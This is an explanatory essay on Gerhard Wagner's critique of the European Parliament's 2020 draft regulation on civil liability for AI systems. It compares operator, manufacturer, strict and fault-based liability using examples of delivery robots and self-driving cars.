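# Gerhard Wagner's critique of the European Parliament's 2020 AI liability proposal

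## The Parliament's draft regulation and Wagner's article

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a resolution with a complete draft regulation attached. The draft set out who must compensate a person whom an AI system has injured or whose property it has damaged. The Parliament chose the operator, roughly whoever runs the system and profits from it. Gerhard Wagner, a tort lawyer at Humboldt University Berlin, replied in 2021 that this was the wrong party because manufacturers determine how safe these systems are. The draft never became law, and the European Commission took a different approach in two proposals of its own in 2022. The disagreement is still relevant because any legislature that writes liability rules for autonomous machines has to decide who pays.

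### One accident, three kinds of claim

Suppose a supermarket runs delivery robots bought from a manufacturer. One robot misjudges a kerb, swerves and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The pedestrian has no contract with anyone involved, so must claim under tort law, the law of compensation for harm outside contract.

The ordinary rule in Europe is fault-based liability, under which the supermarket pays only if it failed to take due care. The pedestrian has to establish what a careful operator would have done and then prove that the supermarket did less. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent panel convened by the Commission, saw difficulties with both steps. There is no settled model yet of how such a machine ought to behave, and working out how its input led to its output can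 be slow and very expensive. There may also be no fault to find, because a developer can use the best knowledge available at launch and the robot can still make a bad choice later. Some legal systems help the victim by presuming fault, so that the defendant has to prove that it was careful.

Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took care. From the nineteenth century onwards, legislators imposed it on things they wanted to permit despite a lasting risk, such as trains, cars and nuclear power. A pedestrian injured by a supermarket's delivery robot would have to show only that the robot caused the injury, and the supermarket could not defend itself by proving that it had been careful. In return, the law often caps the compensation and requires the defendant to insure. The Expert Group thought strict liability suitable for machines of a certain weight and speed that move among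 the public, and gave delivery robots as an example. It was much less keen on strict liability for a surgical robot that stays in one room, where few people are at risk and the patient can rely on a contract.

Product liability falls on the manufacturer instead. Under the Product Liability Directive of 1985 (Directive 85/374/EEC), the pedestrian has to prove damage, a defect in the robot and a causal link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Lawyers often call this strict liability too. The label is a little misleading, because the manufacturer is liable only if the robot is defective, meaning less safe than an average consumer would expect. A robot that misjudges one kerb in a million and breaks someone's leg may well meet that standard of safety. The directive also left it unclear whether software counts as a product.

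These claims can coexist. An operator who has paid the victim under a strict liability rule can try to recover the money from a manufacturer whose product was defective, so the operator may not bear the final cost.

Which of these claims the pedestrian has, and what it is worth, depends heavily on the country, because tort law in the EU is national apart from product liability and a few special fields such as data protection. The Union can change that through a directive or a regulation. A directive sets a result, which each member state passes its own statute to achieve. A regulation applies directly, so the pedestrian could rely on its text in any court in the Union. Directives can leave even basic terms in dispute. More than thirty years after the 1985 directive, the Expert Group noted that there was still no agreement on whether its 500 ECU threshold (the ECU was the euro's predecessor)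 was a minimum loss or a deductible. To avoid such disagreement over the AI rules, the Parliament insisted in 2020 that they take only the form of a regulation.

### From electronic persons to a draft law

Three years earlier, the European Parliament had requested only a directive. Its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) became known for one option it asked the Commission to study, which was to give the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The idea proved highly controversial, although the resolution listed it alongside compulsory insurance and compensation funds and held that, at least for the present, a human must be responsible.

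The Commission set up the Expert Group in March 2018. Its New Technologies Formation, the half of the group that looked beyond product liability, met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and rejected legal personality for machines on practical grounds. Civil liability has to be paid from somebody's assets, and a robot has only the assets people give it. If an autonomous car itself owed the compensation and couldn't cover it, the victims would seek the money from the person who benefits from the car. The car's legal personality would be a formality if it had ample funds.

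The Parliament later built on the group's concept of the "operator", the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it. The group preferred this concept to the older categories of owner, user and keeper, which it found unhelpful. A technology may have two operators. With a privately owned autonomous car, the individual who decides when and where it goes is the frontend operator, and the firm that keeps updating its maps and software is the backend operator. The group wanted strict liability to fall on whichever had more control over the risk.

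On 19 February 2020, alongside its White Paper on artificial intelligence, the European Commission (2020) issued a report on how AI, robots and internet-connected devices affect safety and liability. The Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs was by then preparing its own text under Axel Voss, the member in charge of the file. Voss's draft report for the European Parliament (2020), dated 4 May, made a single party liable, the "deployer", who decides on the use of the system, controls the risk, and benefits from its operation. Backend operators were to fall under the same rules as manufacturers. By October the final version had replaced the deployer with the "operator", which covered both frontend and backend operators, the latter only where the 1985 directive did not already apply. One of Wagner's main complaints concerns the addition of backend operators.

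On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

The Parliament voted by a wide margin for a law that it could not pass, because the right to propose EU legislation belongs, with few exceptions, to the Commission. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of the Parliament's members can request a proposal. The Commission may decline, but it must then justify its refusal, as the law firm Dentons (2017) pointed out after the robotics resolution.

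When Ursula von der Leyen sought the Parliament's votes for the Commission presidency in July 2019, she promised in her political guidelines to answer its requests for legislation with a legislative act, as long as the act respected proportionality, subsidiarity and the EU's standards for good law-making. She did not promise to adopt the Parliament's wording. But the Commission would find it harder to give a vague answer to a finished text than to the loose recommendations of 2017, which is probably why the Parliament wrote fifteen articles.

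### What the draft contained

The draft regulation covered harm to life, health, physical integrity and property anywhere in the Union, as well as significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Operators could not contract out of it. Its central distinction was between high-risk AI systems, which an annex was to list, and all others. The table shows how the main articles apply to the delivery robot accident.

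| Articles | Rule | The pedestrian's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | A frontend operator has some control over the risk of the system's operation and benefits from it. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. "High risk" means a significant potential to cause harm at random and beyond what one can reasonably expect. | The supermarket is the frontend operator. A firm that keeps updating the robots and supplying their data may be a backend operator. |
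| 4 | The operator of a high-risk system is strictly liable. Neither due care nor the system's autonomy is a defence; force majeure is. Operators must have insurance. | If the annex lists delivery robots, the pedestrian need only prove that the robot caused the injury. |
| 5–7 | For high-risk systems, compensation goes up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other harm. Injury claims expire after 30 years; other claims expire 10 years after the damage or 30 years after the operation, whichever comes first. | Medical costs and lost earnings are recoverable. |
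| 8–9 | For all other systems liability is fault-based, but the operator has to prove that it was not at fault. National law governs amounts and time limits. | If the annex does not list delivery robots, the supermarket escapes by proving careful selection, operation, monitoring and updating. |
| 11 | Several operators are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them. | The pedestrian can sue the supermarket alone. It can then recover a share from the backend operator. |

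The Parliament departed from the Expert Group in the last row. The experts would have held the operator with more control liable. Under the draft, control matters only afterwards, when the operators divide the compensation among themselves under Article 12. This helps the pedestrian, who does not have to find out how much influence a distant software provider had over the swerve.

Neither Article 4 nor Article 8 lets the supermarket defend itself by arguing that the robot acted autonomously. The Parliament was worried about that excuse and ruled it out for ordinary systems as well as dangerous ones. The draft did not settle which rule would govern the delivery robot, because the annex was empty.

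### Wagner's article and his case for waiting

Wagner's chair at Humboldt University combines private law, business law and economics, and he is also affiliated with the University of Chicago Law School. His critique is shaped by law and economics, which treats a liability rule partly as a price. People who expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them, so it matters whether the rule reaches those who can do so most cheaply. The Parliament accepted at least the point about incentives. Its resolution opens with the "double role" of liability, which compensates victims and also gives people an economic incentive to avoid causing harm.

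The Expert Group had already cited Wagner's 2019 essay on robots as bearers of liability when it dismissed legal personality. His critique of the draft regulation exists in three versions, all from 2021. The German version appeared in the *Zeitschrift für Europäisches Privatrecht*, a journal of European private law, and Wagner (2023) cites it as ZEuP 2021, 545. The English version, Wagner (2021), *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, is a 34-page working paper dated 14 July 2021. The book version, to which Wagner (2022) refers readers, is a chapter beginning on page 127 of *Law by Algorithm*, by Horst Eidenmüller and Wagner.

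Wagner generally prefers legislators to wait until actual conflicts arise. The Parliament lent this view some support by conceding that high-risk systems were "currently still very rare" and that the discussion was therefore "mostly future-oriented". A legislature in that position has to guess which machines will cause harm and who will be controlling them when they do. A court deciding a real case has the facts of at least one accident, and if it gets the law wrong, a later court can usually correct the mistake more easily than the EU can amend a regulation. The Expert Group also found that existing national law gave victims at least basic protection, so they would have had some recourse while legislators waited.

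But the same group also made the best argument against waiting. The experts argued that leaving liability entirely open discourages new technology even more than strict liability, which people often fear will have this effect. Nobody can predict or easily insure an unknown risk, whereas a statute at least defines its limits. Waiting also hurts victims, because until the legislature acts, a pedestrian whom no special regime protects has to prove fault, which autonomous systems make difficult.

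The experts' point is a good argument for a clear rule but a weaker one for this draft. A supermarket reading the regulation in 2020 could not have told whether its robots would fall under strict liability or presumed fault, so it would have gained only part of the certainty that a clear rule could provide. Wagner's caution is more persuasive against detailed legislation for machines that hardly exist than against any legislation at all.

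Most of Wagner's article concerns the Parliament's choices. He concludes that the focus on the liability of operators, whom he often calls users, is misguided, because manufacturers are the central actors who determine the safety features of AI systems. He thinks the concept of the backend operator creates needless friction with the Product Liability Directive of 1985. He also objects that strict liability for high-risk systems would split the strict liability regimes that member states already have. He argues that fault-based liability for all other systems would force some member states to roll back tort rules that treat victims more generously.

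## Should the operator or the manufacturer pay?

Wagner argues that the law should make whoever controls the risk of an accident pay for it, because having to pay makes people more careful only if they can do something about accidents. The manufacturer of an autonomous machine has that control instead of the user, so he concludes that liability should move from the operator to the manufacturer.

### Who controls a self-driving car?

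The driver of an ordinary car chooses its speed and direction, and a driver who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to slow down near a school. The owner of a self-driving car chooses neither. Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, compares such an owner to a bus passenger, who should not have to pay when the bus hits somebody. The manufacturer programmed the car's behaviour and usually keeps changing it through software updates. Wagner thinks the manufacturer also has to stop the passenger from interfering with the driving, because interference would be far too dangerous. Strict liability would therefore make owners pay for driving that a responsible manufacturer has prevented them from influencing.

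The European Parliament accepted much of this argument. In recital 8 it endorsed the principle that a person who creates or maintains a risk for the public should reduce that risk or pay for the harm. In recital 10 it acknowledged that whoever defines and updates the algorithms has more influence as systems become more autonomous. Wagner and the Parliament mostly disagree about what control is. Wagner means influence over how the machine behaves once it is moving. Article 3(g) defines control as any action that influences the system's operation and thus the extent to which the operator exposes other people to its risks. Under that definition, a supermarket that sends forty robots onto a crowded pavement at lunchtime has control even though it doesn't steer them.

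The Parliament's comparison of this operator to the owner of a car is a decent one. In Germany the keeper of a car, usually its owner, has long been strictly liable for accidents even when someone else is driving. German legislators confirmed in 2021 that the same rules cover autonomous cars, as Wagner himself notes.

The bus comparison is weaker. Bus passengers don't pay for the bus's accidents, but the bus company often does, and the bus company rarely built the bus. A supermarket with a fleet of robots looks much more like the company than like the passenger. The Parliament also meant to spare real passengers, since under recital 11 a user is liable under the regulation only if the user is also an operator. (The line is blurry, though. A frontend operator needs only "a degree of control" and some benefit, and a robotaxi passenger who types in a destination arguably has both.)

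### The case for suing the operator

The Parliament also considered the victim's position, observing in paragraph 10 of the resolution that the operator will often be the victim's first visible contact. The pedestrian with the broken leg can read the supermarket's name on the robot but does not know who wrote its navigation software.

The Parliament intended manufacturers to remain liable. It reasoned in recital 9 that the 1985 Product Liability Directive already covered manufacturers and that national fault-based law usually covered hackers and other outsiders, so the new regulation should concentrate on operators. Under Article 12(3), an operator who had fully compensated the victim could recover the money from the manufacturer of a defective system.

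Visibility is a good reason to let the pedestrian sue the supermarket, but a poor reason to make the supermarket bear the final cost, as the draft does if the robot was not defective. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had debated at length who should bear that cost. In favour of charging manufacturers, it noted that human error used to cause most car accidents, whereas malfunctioning technology will cause most in future. That could make the manufacturer the "cheapest cost avoider", the party able to prevent accidents at the lowest cost. On the other hand, owners still decide when, where and why to use the machine, and benefit directly from using it. If manufacturers had to insure against the accidents, they would pass the premiums on to owners in the price anyway.

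Costs can also pass from operators to manufacturers. If supermarkets pay for accidents, they will look for robots that are cheap to insure, and the manufacturer of a dangerous model will lose customers. This should work well for commercial fleets, whose managers can compare insurance costs across models, but less well for a household buying one car. Wagner's argument is therefore stronger when the operator is a consumer than when it is a business, but the draft's strict liability rule did not distinguish between them.

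In 2022 Wagner still opposed strict operator liability, calling its revival "the worst of all possible outcomes". He cited two other German law professors, Gerald Spindler and Philipp Hacker, as supporters of it. The idea of strict liability for AI has also survived in the Parliament, which published a study in July 2025 calling for a dedicated regime for high-risk systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

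### Is the backend operator just the manufacturer?

The draft took its distinction between frontend and backend operators from the Expert Group. The supermarket is an example of a frontend operator, and a firm that keeps updating the robots and supplying their data is an example of a backend operator. Christiane Wendehorst developed both terms while working with the group, according to the University of Vienna's *JURI recommendations on liability regime for AI adopt concept of ‘frontend operator’* (JURI is the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs).

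Wagner regards the backend operator as more or less identical to the manufacturer, as long as the manufacturer keeps supplying data and digital services after the sale. If he is right, strict liability for backend operators could amount to a second product liability law alongside the 1985 directive.

The Expert Group's report only partly supports Wagner. The experts used a separate term because several people can operate one machine in a meaningful sense. In their example of a privately owned autonomous car, the backend operator is the manufacturer "or another service provider". A mapping company could qualify, and it might well have escaped the 1985 directive because it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The new term therefore covered some firms that "manufacturer" did not.

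The experts' scheme came closer to a second product liability law than the Parliament's draft did. It would have made a manufacturer with more control than the owner strictly liable for accidents even without a defect, on top of its existing liability for defects. The Parliament tried to prevent this overlap. Under Article 3(d), a backend operator counts as an operator only if the 1985 directive does not already cover its liability. In paragraph 8, the Parliament also asked for the revised directive to treat backend operators as manufacturers. Had the Commission followed both requests, the directive would have covered nearly every backend operator, leaving hardly any under the regulation. This untidy drafting supports Wagner's complaint about friction between the two laws, but it is hard to call the result a second product liability law.

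The experts wanted only the operator with more control to be liable, and they expected this to be the frontend operator "very often". To avoid arguments in court, they suggested that legislators could name the liable party. For highly automated cars, this might be the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register.

The Parliament chose joint and several liability in Article 11 instead. Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist, who is owed €100,000, and an independent mapping company had three quarters of the control over the risk. The cyclist can collect the full amount from the car's owner, who can then recover €75,000 from the mapping company. If that company is bankrupt, Article 12 leaves the owner with the shortfall.

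### Article 11 and three kinds of carmaker

The rules become stranger when the backend operator is also the manufacturer. An example would be a carmaker that continuously updates its self-driving cars, assuming the annex of high-risk systems lists such cars.

If the carmaker sells its cars to private owners, each owner is a frontend operator. The carmaker is both a backend operator and a manufacturer, so Article 11 applies the 1985 directive to it. A cyclist hit by one of these cars can recover from the owner without proving a defect, but has to prove one to recover from the carmaker. The owner also has to prove a defect to get the money back from the carmaker, because the carmaker is not treated as an operator and so doesn't owe a share based on its degree of control. Yet the mapping company in the earlier example would have to contribute without any defect, even though it has less influence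 over the car than the carmaker does. This result is odd if liability is supposed to follow control.

Now suppose the carmaker keeps its cars and runs them as a taxi fleet. It is both the manufacturer and the only operator, so under Article 11 the regulation prevails over the directive. The carmaker is now strictly liable, and the cyclist can recover from it without proving a defect, even if the car and its software are identical to those in the first case.

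The result changes again if a subsidiary runs the fleet. The subsidiary, as a separate legal person, becomes the frontend operator, and the parent company is again a backend operator and manufacturer, liable only for defects. A carmaker could therefore avoid strict liability by setting up a subsidiary. If it owns the whole subsidiary, it avoids only part of the burden, because Article 4 requires the frontend operator to insure and the premiums would reduce the group's profits. It avoids more in a joint venture. If the carmaker and a taxi company each own half, the carmaker bears only half the cost of the premiums, even though it alone controls the software.

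All this assumes, as Wagner did when he read the draft, that the directive rules out strict liability for a manufacturer that is only a backend operator. He reports that Herbert Zech, another German law professor, took the directive only to apply first. On Zech's reading, a carmaker that had sold a car without a defect might still be strictly liable as the car's backend operator. Zech (2022), in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability for the operation*, found that the draft had not conclusively settled manufacturers' responsibility.

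Wagner's reading is the more natural one, and it makes the draft look worse. Recital 10 and Article 11 apply the directive to any backend operator who qualifies as a manufacturer, whether or not the victim has a successful claim under it. The other reading also has some support. Article 3(d) excludes a backend operator whose "liability" the directive already covers, and one could argue that the directive covers no liability where there was no defect. Article 4 also lets backend operators meet their duty to insure with product liability insurance, which would be odd if none of them were manufacturers.

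Article 2(3) preserves additional product liability claims against an operator. A cyclist hit by a taxi that the carmaker itself operates could therefore presumably still rely on the 1985 directive, for instance if the loss exceeded the regulation's lower ceiling, even though the regulation "prevails". But Article 2(3) does not create a strict liability claim against a carmaker that sells its cars rather than operating them.

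The definition of the frontend operator causes more trouble. The Expert Group had reserved the term for the person "primarily deciding on" the use of the technology, but the Parliament moved that idea into a recital and left only control and benefit in the definition. A carmaker that updates the cars it has sold and earns money from their data seems to meet both criteria. Under a literal reading, the carmaker would also be a frontend operator, and Article 11 would then give priority to the regulation and the directive at the same time.

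### How many trips should the robot make?

Wagner's control argument concerns the level of care, meaning how safely a machine carries out each trip. Accidents also depend on the level of activity, meaning how many trips it makes. A supermarket may have no influence over how its robot crosses a road, but it decides whether to send the robot out.

Suppose a delivery trip is worth 10 to the supermarket and costs 6 to run. It also causes average harm of 5 to other people, which no reasonable amount of care by anyone can prevent. The trip is a bad idea overall, because 10 − 6 − 5 = −1. Whether the supermarket cancels it depends on the liability rule.

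| Rule | Supermarket's cost of one more trip | Supermarket's gain | Does the trip go ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault-based liability | 6 | 4 | Yes, and the victims bear the harm |
| Strict operator liability | 6 + 5 = 11 | −1 | No |
| Manufacturer pays for all harm and raises the purchase price | 6 | 4 | Yes, because the supermarket has already paid the higher price |
| Manufacturer pays for all harm and charges 5 per trip | 6 + 5 = 11 | −1 | No |
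| Manufacturer pays only for defects | 6 | 4 | Yes, and the victims bear the harm |

Under fault-based liability, a careful supermarket pays nothing for the harm its robot causes, so it has no reason to stop using the robot. Strict operator liability makes the supermarket treat that harm as its own cost. This is the best economic argument for the Parliament's approach, and it holds even if the supermarket cannot influence how the robot drives.

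In 2022, Wagner agreed that an operator can reduce accidents by using the machine less, but thought that prices could achieve the same thing. A manufacturer liable for accidents can charge customers according to how much they use the machine, much as motor insurers already do. In one example, a charge of 5 per trip has the same effect as strict operator liability.

This reply is good but incomplete. Strict operator liability also depends on someone measuring use, because the draft required operators of high-risk systems to buy insurance. A supermarket that pays a flat annual premium has no more reason to cancel a trip than one that paid a higher price for its robots. The manufacturer may be better placed than an insurer to charge accurately for use, since it often receives data from every machine.

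The charge must reflect the risk of the particular trip. Suppose the expected harm is 1 at dawn but 9 outside a school at three o'clock. A uniform charge of 5 stops the dawn trip, which would have produced a net benefit of 3. It also allows the supermarket to make a trip past the school that is worth 12 to it, even though that trip produces a net loss of 3.

Comparing this reply with the end of the same article reveals a more serious problem, though Wagner does not draw the inference himself. His manufacturer will charge 5 per trip only if it expects to pay for harm that reasonable care cannot prevent. Product liability requires a defect, under both the 1985 directive and the 2024 directive that replaces it, and Wagner regards a defect as another way of describing a breach of the manufacturer's duty of care. If the manufacturer took all reasonable care, there is normally no defect and it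 owes nothing. It then has no accident costs to pass on, and the trip goes ahead as it would under fault-based liability. Pricing by use can therefore replace strict operator liability only if manufacturers pay for harm even when the product has no defect. Wagner thought this worth considering for a future world dominated by AI systems, but in 2022 he called it a "radical step" that the current technology did not justify.

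Wagner's understanding of a defect narrows the gap slightly. Where reasonable precautions cannot remove a risk, he would weigh the product's benefits against its manufacturing costs and the harm it causes, so a robot that did more harm than good overall could be defective. But this test applies to the robot as a whole, not to each trip. If the average trip is worth 15, the robot passes easily, and the supermarket still has no reason to cancel the trips worth only 10.

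Wagner could also reply that the gap will hardly matter because the remaining harm will be small. He expects autonomous systems to reduce accidents significantly in many sectors. If the expected harm per trip falls from 5 to 0.5, the trip worth 10 becomes worth making, and the supermarket makes the wrong decision only about trips worth between 6 and 6.5.

Strict operator liability matters more for machines that remain dangerous despite reasonable care, and how much it would add to existing law depends on the country. In France, a general rule of strict liability applies to any physical thing, so it already covers robots. German law imposes strict liability only for particular sources of danger, such as cars and aircraft, and the operator of any other machine would generally pay only if at fault.

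## High risk, ordinary risk and what the victim receives

The European Parliament's draft reserved strict liability for high-risk AI systems, those with a significant potential to cause harm at random and beyond what people can reasonably expect. Under Article 3(c), whether the potential is significant depends on how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, how autonomously the system decides, and how and where somebody uses it.

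Wagner reduces all this to the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity, and he counts only the risk that remains once people have taken every precaution that is worth its cost. For example, a machine might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €100,000 of harm, which is an expected harm of €100 a year. A sensor that costs €30 a year and cuts the chance to 1 in 5,000 is worth buying because it reduces the expected harm by €80, to €20. A second sensor for another €25 a year is not worth buying, since it could save €20 at most. The remaining €20 a year is the risk that Wagner counts, and he would call a machine high-risk if this remainder were large.

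His formula drops the word "random", which had a purpose. Recital 13 explains it with bystanders on a public square or in a neighbouring house, whom nobody can identify before the machine starts. It contrasts them with hospital patients, who have usually agreed to the operation. A surgical robot could therefore score badly on Wagner's formula and still not be high-risk under the draft. That seems defensible, because a bystander has no chance to refuse the risk. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ (2023), in *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, counted the victim's inability to avoid the danger among the accepted reasons for strict liability. (The group consists of officials from Germany's state justice ministries.)

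The phrase about reasonable expectations is harder to defend. Cars are the standard example of a machine that deserves strict liability, yet they kill people in ways everyone expects. A machine that does more harm than people can reasonably expect sounds more like a defective product.

### A closed list with nothing on it

The Parliament required an exhaustive list in the annex so that an operator could look up its machine and buy the right insurance before using it. Under this definition alone, a supermarket might have learned only after an accident that it was strictly liable, and courts in different countries could have reached different answers about the same robot. German legislators already name each source of danger in a statute, and both Wagner and the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ oppose a general clause that would leave the choice to judges.

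Because a closed list goes out of date, the Commission was to review it at least every six months. Any change would take effect six months after adoption, so a new and dangerous machine could be in use for a year under the milder rule. In paragraph 21 of the resolution, the Parliament proposed that an unlisted system the Commission had not yet assessed should fall under strict liability if it repeatedly caused serious harm, and that a later listing should apply retroactively from the first proven incident. The draft's articles contain no such rule. It would have removed much of the certainty that the list was supposed to provide, since an operator could be strictly liable for an accident it had no duty to insure against at the time.

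Axel Voss's draft report for the European Parliament, from spring 2020, did have a list. It named five kinds of system:

- drones
- vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, which can drive without a human ready to take over
- autonomous traffic management systems
- autonomous robots
- autonomous devices for cleaning public places

By October the list was gone, leaving the adopted annex empty. The Arbeitsgruppe welcomed the deletion. It found "autonomous robots" far too vague, doubted that cleaning devices and traffic management systems were especially dangerous, and pointed out that German law already imposed strict liability for cars and drones. Like Wagner, it took the empty annex as a sign that the Parliament could not agree on what to include.

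A more charitable explanation for the empty annex is that the Parliament was requesting a proposal, so the Commission could fill the annex before anyone voted on a binding law. But an empty annex in the final regulation would have been a serious problem. EU law lets the legislature delegate only the non-essential parts of a statute to the Commission, and the entire scope of strict liability hardly seems non-essential.

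### Lawnmower, street sweeper, car and drone

Wagner thinks that putting software in control of a machine does not change the machine's risk category. He discusses a lawnmower, a street sweeper, a car and a drone. A lawnmower is a modest danger to other people and a car is a serious one, whether a person or software steers it.

Cars and drones fit his argument well. Germany's strict liability for the keepers of cars covers self-driving ones, and section 33 of the Aviation Act applies to drones in the same way. A separate EU regime for autonomous versions would have split these rules, so that a cyclist hit by a conventional car would claim under German law and one hit by a self-driving car would claim under the regulation, with different limits and kinds of compensation. It is hard to see a reason for treating the two cyclists differently.

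The lawnmower mostly fits too. Its blade, weight and speed limit the harm it can do, and software changes none of them. But software does change the likelihood of an accident, which is one of the two factors in Wagner's formula. A robot mower may fail to detect a toddler whom a person would have seen. A self-driving car may be so much safer than a human driver that it eventually stops being high-risk under his test. Accident statistics are therefore needed to determine whether autonomy changes a machine's risk category, and the answer could differ from one machine to the next.

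The street sweeper is the most difficult example for Wagner's argument. German law exempts keepers of vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h from strict liability. When German legislators regulated autonomous driving in 2021, they removed this exemption for vehicles driving autonomously. The keeper of a slow sweeper that meets the statute's definition of an autonomous vehicle is therefore exempt only when a person is driving it. Legislators in Wagner's own country have thus treated autonomy as a reason for stricter liability, though he may think this a mistake.

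The bigger weakness in the lawnmower example is that the Parliament had a second reason for strict liability, the difficulty of proving fault. In recital 3 it warned that opacity and the number of people involved could make it impossible to establish who controlled the risk or which code caused the harm. It added in recital 7 that victims might go uncompensated because they could not prove anyone's fault, and in recital 12 that bystanders often have no contract to rely on. Voss had made this the main justification for his draft. If a neighbour's robot mower throws a stone through a window while the neighbour is at work, the mower is no more dangerous than a hand-pushed one, but the claim is harder to win because the neighbour cannot say what happened.

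The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ answered that a problem of proof calls for new rules of proof. Opacity makes an accident harder to explain afterwards, but no more likely to happen. Courts or legislators can respond by easing or reversing the burden of proof. As the group reports, Herbert Zech was less optimistic in his expert opinion for the 2022 German Jurists' Forum, a congress that debates law reform. He argued that learning, networked machines have so many possible causes of failure that it can be impossible to identify a culprit, and that better rules of proof would not make anyone bear these risks in full. Strict liability avoids the problem because the victim need not find a culprit.

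Zech is right that reversing the burden of proof does not help the victim when everyone was careful. But the draft did not use opacity to decide where strict liability applied. A robot mower's software can be as opaque as a car's, yet only the car would be a likely candidate for the annex. Difficulty of proof is therefore a good argument for Article 8, which helps the victims of all unlisted systems, but it does not explain well why some systems belong under Article 4.

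### Can the operator of an autonomous machine be at fault?

Article 8 made operators of unlisted systems liable for fault. Wagner considers this a contradiction when the system is autonomous, because the more autonomous the system is, the less the operator does that could be careless. For example, a person can be at fault for driving badly, but the operator of an autonomous vehicle does not drive it.

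"Contradiction" is too strong, because the operator still has to choose a suitable machine, set it up, monitor it and install its updates. Article 8(2) lists these duties, and a warehouse operator who ignores three safety updates is plainly at fault when the robot runs somebody over. Wagner's point holds for the accidents that remain after the operator has done all this. In its 2019 report on robotics, the Arbeitsgruppe had also noted that an autonomous system may cause harm without any careless act by the operator, which leaves a gap in fault-based liability. Close monitoring would narrow that gap, but an operator who pays someone to watch every robot loses much of the benefit of having robots.

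Digital vicarious liability would close part of the gap. In most European countries, an employer must pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee well. The operator of a robot would be liable for the robot's misconduct in the same way. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended a similar rule in 2019 for machines that do the work of human helpers.

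The difference is clearest in a warehouse where a robot injures a visitor.

| What happened | Article 8 | Digital vicarious liability | Strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The warehouse skipped an update, and the robot hit a visitor it should have detected | Warehouse pays | Warehouse pays | Warehouse pays |
| The warehouse maintained the robot perfectly, but it hit a visitor whom a careful forklift driver would have seen | Warehouse does not pay | Warehouse pays | Warehouse pays |
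| The visitor fainted in front of the robot, too late for any driver or machine to stop | Warehouse does not pay | Warehouse does not pay | Warehouse pays |

In the middle row, the visitor no longer needs to know anything about the warehouse's maintenance or the robot's code. The visitor only has to show that the robot behaved badly, perhaps with a camera recording.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as bad behaviour by a robot. The Expert Group suggested comparing the robot with a human helper at first, and with other available machines once machines outperform humans. This works for ordinary mistakes, but less well when a robot has half as many accidents as a forklift driver and occasionally makes a mistake that no driver would make. A court will hold the warehouse liable if it judges that single mistake, but may not if it judges the robot's overall record.

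Digital vicarious liability is also in slight tension with Wagner's argument about control, since the warehouse has no more influence over the robot's choices under this rule than under any other. But employers do not control a forklift driver's every movement either. And where the robot's misconduct reveals a defect, the warehouse can recover the money from the manufacturer, who then bears the cost, roughly as Wagner wants.

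### Would Article 8 have changed national law?

Wagner also objects that Article 8 merely repeats national law, because every member state already has fault-based liability. His English text does not discuss Article 8(2), which makes the operator prove that it was not at fault. Zech's *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability* describes the rule as a presumption of fault, and the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ reads it the same way.

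This would have been a real change for German victims. Someone injured by an ordinary machine in Germany generally has to prove that the operator was careless. German law presumes fault only in particular situations, such as harm done by an employee or a collapsing building. In September 2022 the German Jurists' Forum voted in favour of extending this presumption to operators of digital autonomous systems, which suggests that German law did not already cover them.

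Recital 18 removes some of the benefit of reversing the burden of proof. Courts should presume that an operator chose its system carefully if the system was certified, maintained it carefully if it installed every update, and operated it carefully if it regularly monitored the system and reported irregularities to the manufacturer. A well-organised warehouse operator could document that it met all these conditions, and an injured visitor would again have to prove fault. The reversal would therefore mainly help people injured by operators who kept poor records.

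Two other parts of Article 8 went beyond ordinary fault-based liability:

- Under Article 8(3), an operator had to pay for harm caused by a hacker if the hacker was untraceable or had no money. The operator's own care was apparently no defence.
- Under Article 8(4), the manufacturer had to give information to the operator or the victim on request, to the extent that the claim justified it.

Wagner's objection that Article 8 is merely repetitive therefore fails. His opposite concern, that it would displace national rules that give victims more protection, is much better founded.

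A shopper hit by a supermarket's cleaning robot in France can rely on the general French rule of strict liability for things. Under Article 8 of the proposal, the operator of an unlisted system "shall be subject to fault-based liability", so the supermarket could escape liability by proving that it had looked after the robot. Because a regulation takes precedence over conflicting national law, the proposal could have left this shopper worse off, even though it was meant to protect victims.

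Recital 17 seems to rule this out, since it keeps unlisted systems subject to fault-based liability "unless stricter national laws and consumer protection legislation ...". Voss's draft had no such exception, so someone in the Parliament evidently noticed the problem and tried to solve it.

The proposal solves this problem only in a recital. The Court of Justice of the EU has long held that a recital cannot justify departing from the operative text, and here the operative text suggests the opposite. Article 8 contains no exception for stricter national law. Article 9 leaves only time limits and the amount and extent of compensation to the member states. Under Article 4(5), the regulation prevails over national liability regimes when they classify an AI system differently for the purposes of strict liability. Voss had explained that the regulation should always prevail in such conflicts, and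 the Parliament kept his paragraph unchanged.

A French court could still try to save the national rule. Article 4(5) is in the chapter on high-risk systems, so the court might apply it only to systems on the list and use recital 17 to interpret Article 8 generously. That would probably match what the Parliament wanted. But the shopper would have to win an argument about the status of recitals, which one more sentence in Article 8 would have made unnecessary.

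### How much would the victim get?

Wagner contrasts the draft's ceilings of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage with German limits of €10 million and €2 million for automated driving. His figures are correct. Section 12 of the Road Traffic Act sets the German limits as totals for all the victims of one accident, and they are twice the limits for conventional cars.

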